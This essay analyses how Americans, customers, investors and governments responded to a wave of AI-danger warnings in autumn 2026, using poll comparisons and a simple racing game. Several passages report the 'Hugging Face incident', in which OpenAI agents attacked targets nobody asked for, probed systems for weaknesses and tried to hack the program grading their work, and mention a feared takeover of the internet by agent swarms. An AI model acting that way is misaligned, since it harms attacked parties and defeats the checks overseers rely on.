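Researchers should repeat the test with people who decide what software companies buy, because members of the public don't. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, recruited 2,000 British and American managers for an experiment on AI adoption, so a large sample is feasible. Managers could choose between a free trial of an AI product for their team and a gift card of similar value.

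## The warnings of September 2026 and what followed

In September 2026, a departing employee, a colleague who stayed and three company heads all warned about AI within little more than a week. Americans weren't randomly assigned to hear them, so the warnings' effect is harder to isolate than that of an article in an experiment. But pollsters had asked some of the same questions earlier, so the answers can be compared, and customers, investors and governments had nearly three months to act.

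### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said the companies' safety work could not withstand commercial pressure, because researchers who see the hazards keep working in the belief that a competitor will move faster if they stop. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build this kind of AI. He was leaving the industry altogether.

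The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His reply reflects badly on a company that markets itself on safety, though it also implies that Anthropic expects someone to build something extremely powerful.

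In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

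He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared researching those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models do show the relevant faults, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other developers.

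The slowdown therefore depends mostly on the second step, and a simple game shows why a developer might refuse to go first. Suppose two developers each value the outcome at 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does (10 instead of 8, or 5 instead of 2), so both race and get 5, although both would prefer 8. An enforceable agreement would solve this.

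The same arithmetic applies to two companies that agree to hold back their products and stop competing. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Such an agreement could protect the public, the companies' profits, or both.

By 16 September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also called for slower development, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). President Trump, however, called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

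### Why most of the polls cannot be compared

Comparing polls that asked different questions can easily suggest a dramatic effect on public opinion. YouGov (2023) asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked again that November, 43% were. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".

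The questions differ, so the thirty-point gap doesn't show that concern rose by that much in less than three years. People may more readily say they are concerned about something that could potentially threaten survival than about the end of the human race. Results also varied with the wording of other polls that autumn. The Express Tribune reported a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, including 17% who thought it "almost certain". In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

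How pollsters recruit people also affects survey results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly chosen participants and left out panels that anyone can join. As his reason, he cites a poll of one such panel in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the question to a random sample. People sign up for YouGov's panel too, but its figures are still useful for measuring change, because a bias that stays constant affects earlier and later surveys equally.

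### What changed on repeated questions

National figures from three pollsters allow a fairer comparison across September. Quinnipiac had asked in March about harm from AI in people's daily lives. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports an Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September that repeated a question from August. The third pollster, Navigator Research, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

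| Answer | Pollster | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) | −2 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | +3 |
| The US should regulate AI more | Navigator Research | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) | +6 |
| AI is one of my top five issues for the president and Congress | Navigator Research | 11% (August) | 21% (October) | +10 |

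Small changes between polls can be due to chance. If the two polls have margins of error *m*₁ and *m*₂, then

margin of error of the change = √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²)

The September Reuters poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is about 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise may be due to chance, as may Quinnipiac's 2-point fall. With samples of about 1,000 people, Navigator's 6-point rise in support for regulation would be just outside the margin, and its 10-point rise in priority would be far outside it.

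The priority figures are the most informative because Navigator measured them several times. From December 2025 to August 2026, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% to 11%, or about half a point a month. The rise sped up at about the time of the warnings, with a gain of five points by September and another five by early October. AI was still well behind the cost of living, which 61% of people named, but it had drawn level with crime and taxes.

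The change in support for regulation is harder to date. Navigator's earlier figure is from ten months before, so some or all of the six-point change could have happened before Coxon resigned.

Quinnipiac's flat result is only weak evidence against the alarm claim, because the question was about harm in people's day-to-day lives. A person can come to fear a future catastrophe without expecting AI to harm their daily life. Smokers in the trial of picture warnings similarly reported more fear without changing their estimates of the risk. Quinnipiac also found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Amodei's essay and the summer's news were largely about autonomous agents, so most of the public had evidently not adopted the industry's priorities.

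Americans were willing to support a slowdown. In the Reuters poll, 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 47% wanted developers to slow down while 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose continued development. These results match the alarm claim's central prediction, that people will support restriction after warnings. But none of these questions has an earlier result for comparison, so the polls can't establish whether the warnings caused that support.

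In Britain the comparison goes back further. YouGov (2023), after asking the question for six years, reported a sudden ten-point increase in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. The extinction statement had appeared that year, but so had a great deal of news about ChatGPT. In September 2026 YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* again found worry rising after a week of warnings. Two rises after separate waves of warnings are better evidence of an effect than one, though both came when AI itself was advancing quickly.

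### The gap between the parties

Democrats and Republicans had begun to diverge on AI well before September's warning from an executive and a president's denial, which might be expected to split the public by party. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share had dropped nine points since 2023. In June 2026, according to Roser, the share was 56% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans.

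Fear of extinction shows the clearest change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Over those three years of warnings about AI danger, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If the arguments alone had caused the rise, we would expect concern to have grown at least somewhat among conservatives too. Liberals may have come to distrust technology companies for other reasons, such as their executives' closeness to the Trump administration, and found the warnings more believable as a result.

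Two more surveys help show the size of the gap. YouGov (2026) asked about AI's long-term impact in May, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18 to 21 September. The questions differ, so the table does not show a trend.

| Answer | Pollster and month in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
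| Pessimistic about AI's long-term impact | YouGov, May | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC News, October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| The US should regulate AI more | Navigator Research, October | 74% | 61% | 13 |

Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to see a serious danger, but 61% of them still wanted more regulation, compared with 56% of independents. In the Politico poll, 60% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 44% supported a pause. Trump made his remark midway through that poll's three days of interviews, so few respondents can have had long to absorb it.

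Americans responded similarly to the Tylenol warning, with more people supporting guidelines than believing the claim. A legislator can find majority support for AI rules among Republican voters without persuading them that AI may kill everyone. These voters may have other dangers in mind. In the ABC News poll, 73% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems.

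### Sincere but not trusted

Until the Politico poll, the dispute over whether developers mean their warnings lacked good figures on public opinion. About half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Michael Serazio's account of the warnings as marketing is therefore a minority view among the people he expects them to influence. His account could still be right, because advertising can influence people who don't recognise it as advertising.

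People can believe that executives are sincere without trusting them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. In the Reuters poll, 73% thought the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. When Navigator asked people to choose the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 21% included AI companies, while 48% included independent experts from outside the industry and government.

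These answers are consistent, because a person who believes that Amodei truly fears his own product has good reason not to want him in charge of it. But a single poll cannot show that trust fell, as the distrust claim predicts, and many Americans already disliked large technology companies. To test the claim, a pollster will need to repeat Quinnipiac's question after the next wave of warnings and ask separately about people who, like Coxon, no longer work for a developer.

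### What else was in the news

The Hugging Face incident makes it especially hard to attribute any change in opinion to the warnings. It happened over the summer and was in the news before Coxon resigned, so the August polls may already reflect some of its effect. More details came out during September. On the 16th, the day before the Reuters poll began, The Express Tribune carried a report that the agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

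An event like this could frighten people even without warnings from executives. It was also one of Amodei's two reasons for writing his essay, so many people heard about the incident and the warning together. Most people in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of the incident, so the warnings may have changed opinion partly by telling people about it. In that case, both contributed, and their effects can't be clearly separated.

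Fear of losing jobs to AI is older and more widespread than fear of extinction. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that in early June 53% of Americans worried that AI could put jobs in their household at risk. YouGov found that about 35% of American workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI in each of four surveys starting in July 2023. In October 65% of Americans told the ABC News pollsters that there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

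Young adults had also become more worried about AI before the warnings. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about it, the first time a majority had been. Data centres were another local grievance, and about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones. Congressional elections were due on 3 November, so candidates had a reason to talk about these issues.

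Even a poll about the right subject can mix these fears. Navigator reports that 44% of people chose safety and security as one of their two main concerns about AI, ahead of the economy at 35%. But its description of that concern included cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons as well as AI threatening humanity, so the 44% figure doesn't separate people worried about scams from people worried by warnings like Amodei's.

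Comparing people who heard the warnings with people who didn't would not isolate the warnings' effect. In the Reuters poll, 69% of Americans had followed news of companies calling for slower development. They probably also followed the Hugging Face story more closely than the others did, and already cared more about AI. Daily polls could do better, because Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply came on different days. The essay could not have caused a jump on 9 September, for instance.

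### Customers and investors

The available figures show no sign of the surge in use that the demand claim predicts. A quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use at work was rising gradually. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Gallup's figures are for the third quarter, which ended only three weeks after Coxon resigned, so they are more useful as a baseline than as evidence of any effect.

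OpenAI's revenue is a more sensitive measure. At the end of November it was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The $70 billion figure that many outlets reported in September is not comparable because it counted sales through partners in full, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

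OpenAI's revenue apparently neither grew nor fell in October and November, which suggests that the warnings didn't quickly bring in customers or drive large numbers away. But this is one company over a short period. OpenAI's agents had also caused the incident, and it faced strong competitors, so it could have lost enough customers for those reasons to cancel out a gain from the warnings. Revenue could still rise later, as orders did in the experiments where warnings had a delayed effect.

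Public opinion of AI and use of it can also change independently. In the ABC News poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation. People can use a chatbot every day and still want the government to restrict its developer, just as drivers can support speed limits. So the alarm claim could be entirely right about voters even if the companies lose no subscriptions.

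Anthropic had filed for a public offering by October. In an amended filing on 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that accelerates AI development. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen in current models. Meeting the threshold is a reason for more caution under the policy, but an investor could just as easily read it as a promise of rapid improvement.

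Of the danger warnings, this passage in the share filing comes closest to a sales pitch. But American law requires companies to disclose important risks to investors, who can sue over omissions. Anthropic would have had to say something about this whether or not it helped sell shares.

The price of the offering could not show whether the warnings had affected the company's value, because a price above May's valuation would also reflect new models, new customers and the state of the stock market. The best evidence would come from comparing several AI companies' share prices in the hours after only one of them issued a warning, provided that company released no product that day.

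### What governments did

Governments responded to the warnings in several ways that autumn, but none of the responses in the table had put a legal duty on a developer by early December.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Legal force | Relation to what developers asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress | September | Would be binding, but has not become law | Goes much further |
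| "Constitution" signed by technology leaders at the White House | 29 September | Companies police themselves | Less than the compulsory evaluators Amodei wanted |
| Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force | 4 October | Sets no rules for developers | Amodei's plan did not include one |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November | None | Partly matches, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed |

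Trump met technology leaders at the White House on 29 September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia appeared with him afterwards. Five days later Trump announced the task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). This was a noticeable change from mid-September, when Trump had called the danger a hoax, but it did not extend to legislation. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

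Self-regulation with the president's approval looks like regulatory capture through weak rules, much like the voluntary commitments of July 2023. The companies were also working on their own standards, and The Express Tribune carried a report on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were creating a body to set them. But Amodei had asked governments to go further and require outside evaluators at every leading developer. His request can't show whether the government was less willing to regulate than he was, or whether he could safely ask for a rule he didn't expect to get.

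A law requiring AI companies to accept evaluators would probably suit Anthropic, which had already agreed to accept them, much as California's SB 53 did. The public would support it too. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Neither public support nor convenience for Anthropic would show whether it was a good law.

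Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). No developer that hopes to build superintelligence could want this. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Amodei had written that developers should pursue such self-improvement very carefully, "if at all", so legislators can quote him in support of this ban, although he did not propose it.

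The Paris Call is the only response in the table that more than one government signed. Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Amodei's second and third steps would need several of them to take part. If Google stayed out of a slowdown, Anthropic and OpenAI would be in the position of the developer that gets 2 in the game above.

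Later in November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, and British prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

The warnings also brought criticism of Anthropic, which had done most to spread them. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's main charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including both safety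 researchers and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

This statement is not binding, but it is fairly direct evidence for part of the distrust claim. The critics used Anthropic's own warning to attack its credibility, shortly before the company hoped to sell shares to the public. Their argument resembles Cal Newport's argument that a developer that believes in the danger should stop. But the signatories do not represent the public, and many had followed Anthropic closely for years.

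### How the explanations fare

Paris Marx is right that stories of rogue AI win press coverage, since more than two-thirds of Americans followed the calls for a slowdown. There is no comparable evidence that these stories impress investors, and the attention brought AI companies little obvious benefit with the general public. Few people trusted the companies' leaders, most wanted slower development, and OpenAI's revenue was flat. A defender of Marx could reply that the warnings were aimed at a few hundred large investors, whose opinions would not show up in a national poll. That version of the claim is harder to disprove, and it needs evidence from the investors themselves.

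Amodei says Anthropic has warned about AI's dangers and argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. Anthropic has faced such accusations, and the November statement shows that a warning can hurt whoever issues it. However, Amodei gives up less in his essay than its title suggests. Outside evaluators would see some of Anthropic's secrets and could embarrass it, but Anthropic did not promise to delay a model while its competitors carried on. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He risked little by publishing the essay compared with Coxon, who left the industry.

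Stanciuc offers a third explanation, in which the developers all seem to believe the risk is real, but none thinks it can stop alone because that would give the lead to whoever worries least. This fits Hubinger's reply and Amodei's plan better than the idea that the warnings are marketing. It is also convenient for the companies, since it excuses each of them for continuing. Outsiders could test it if governments ever offered the enforceable agreement Amodei asks for. A developer that had continued only because it couldn't stop alone would sign, while one that had used the warnings as advertising would find a reason to object.
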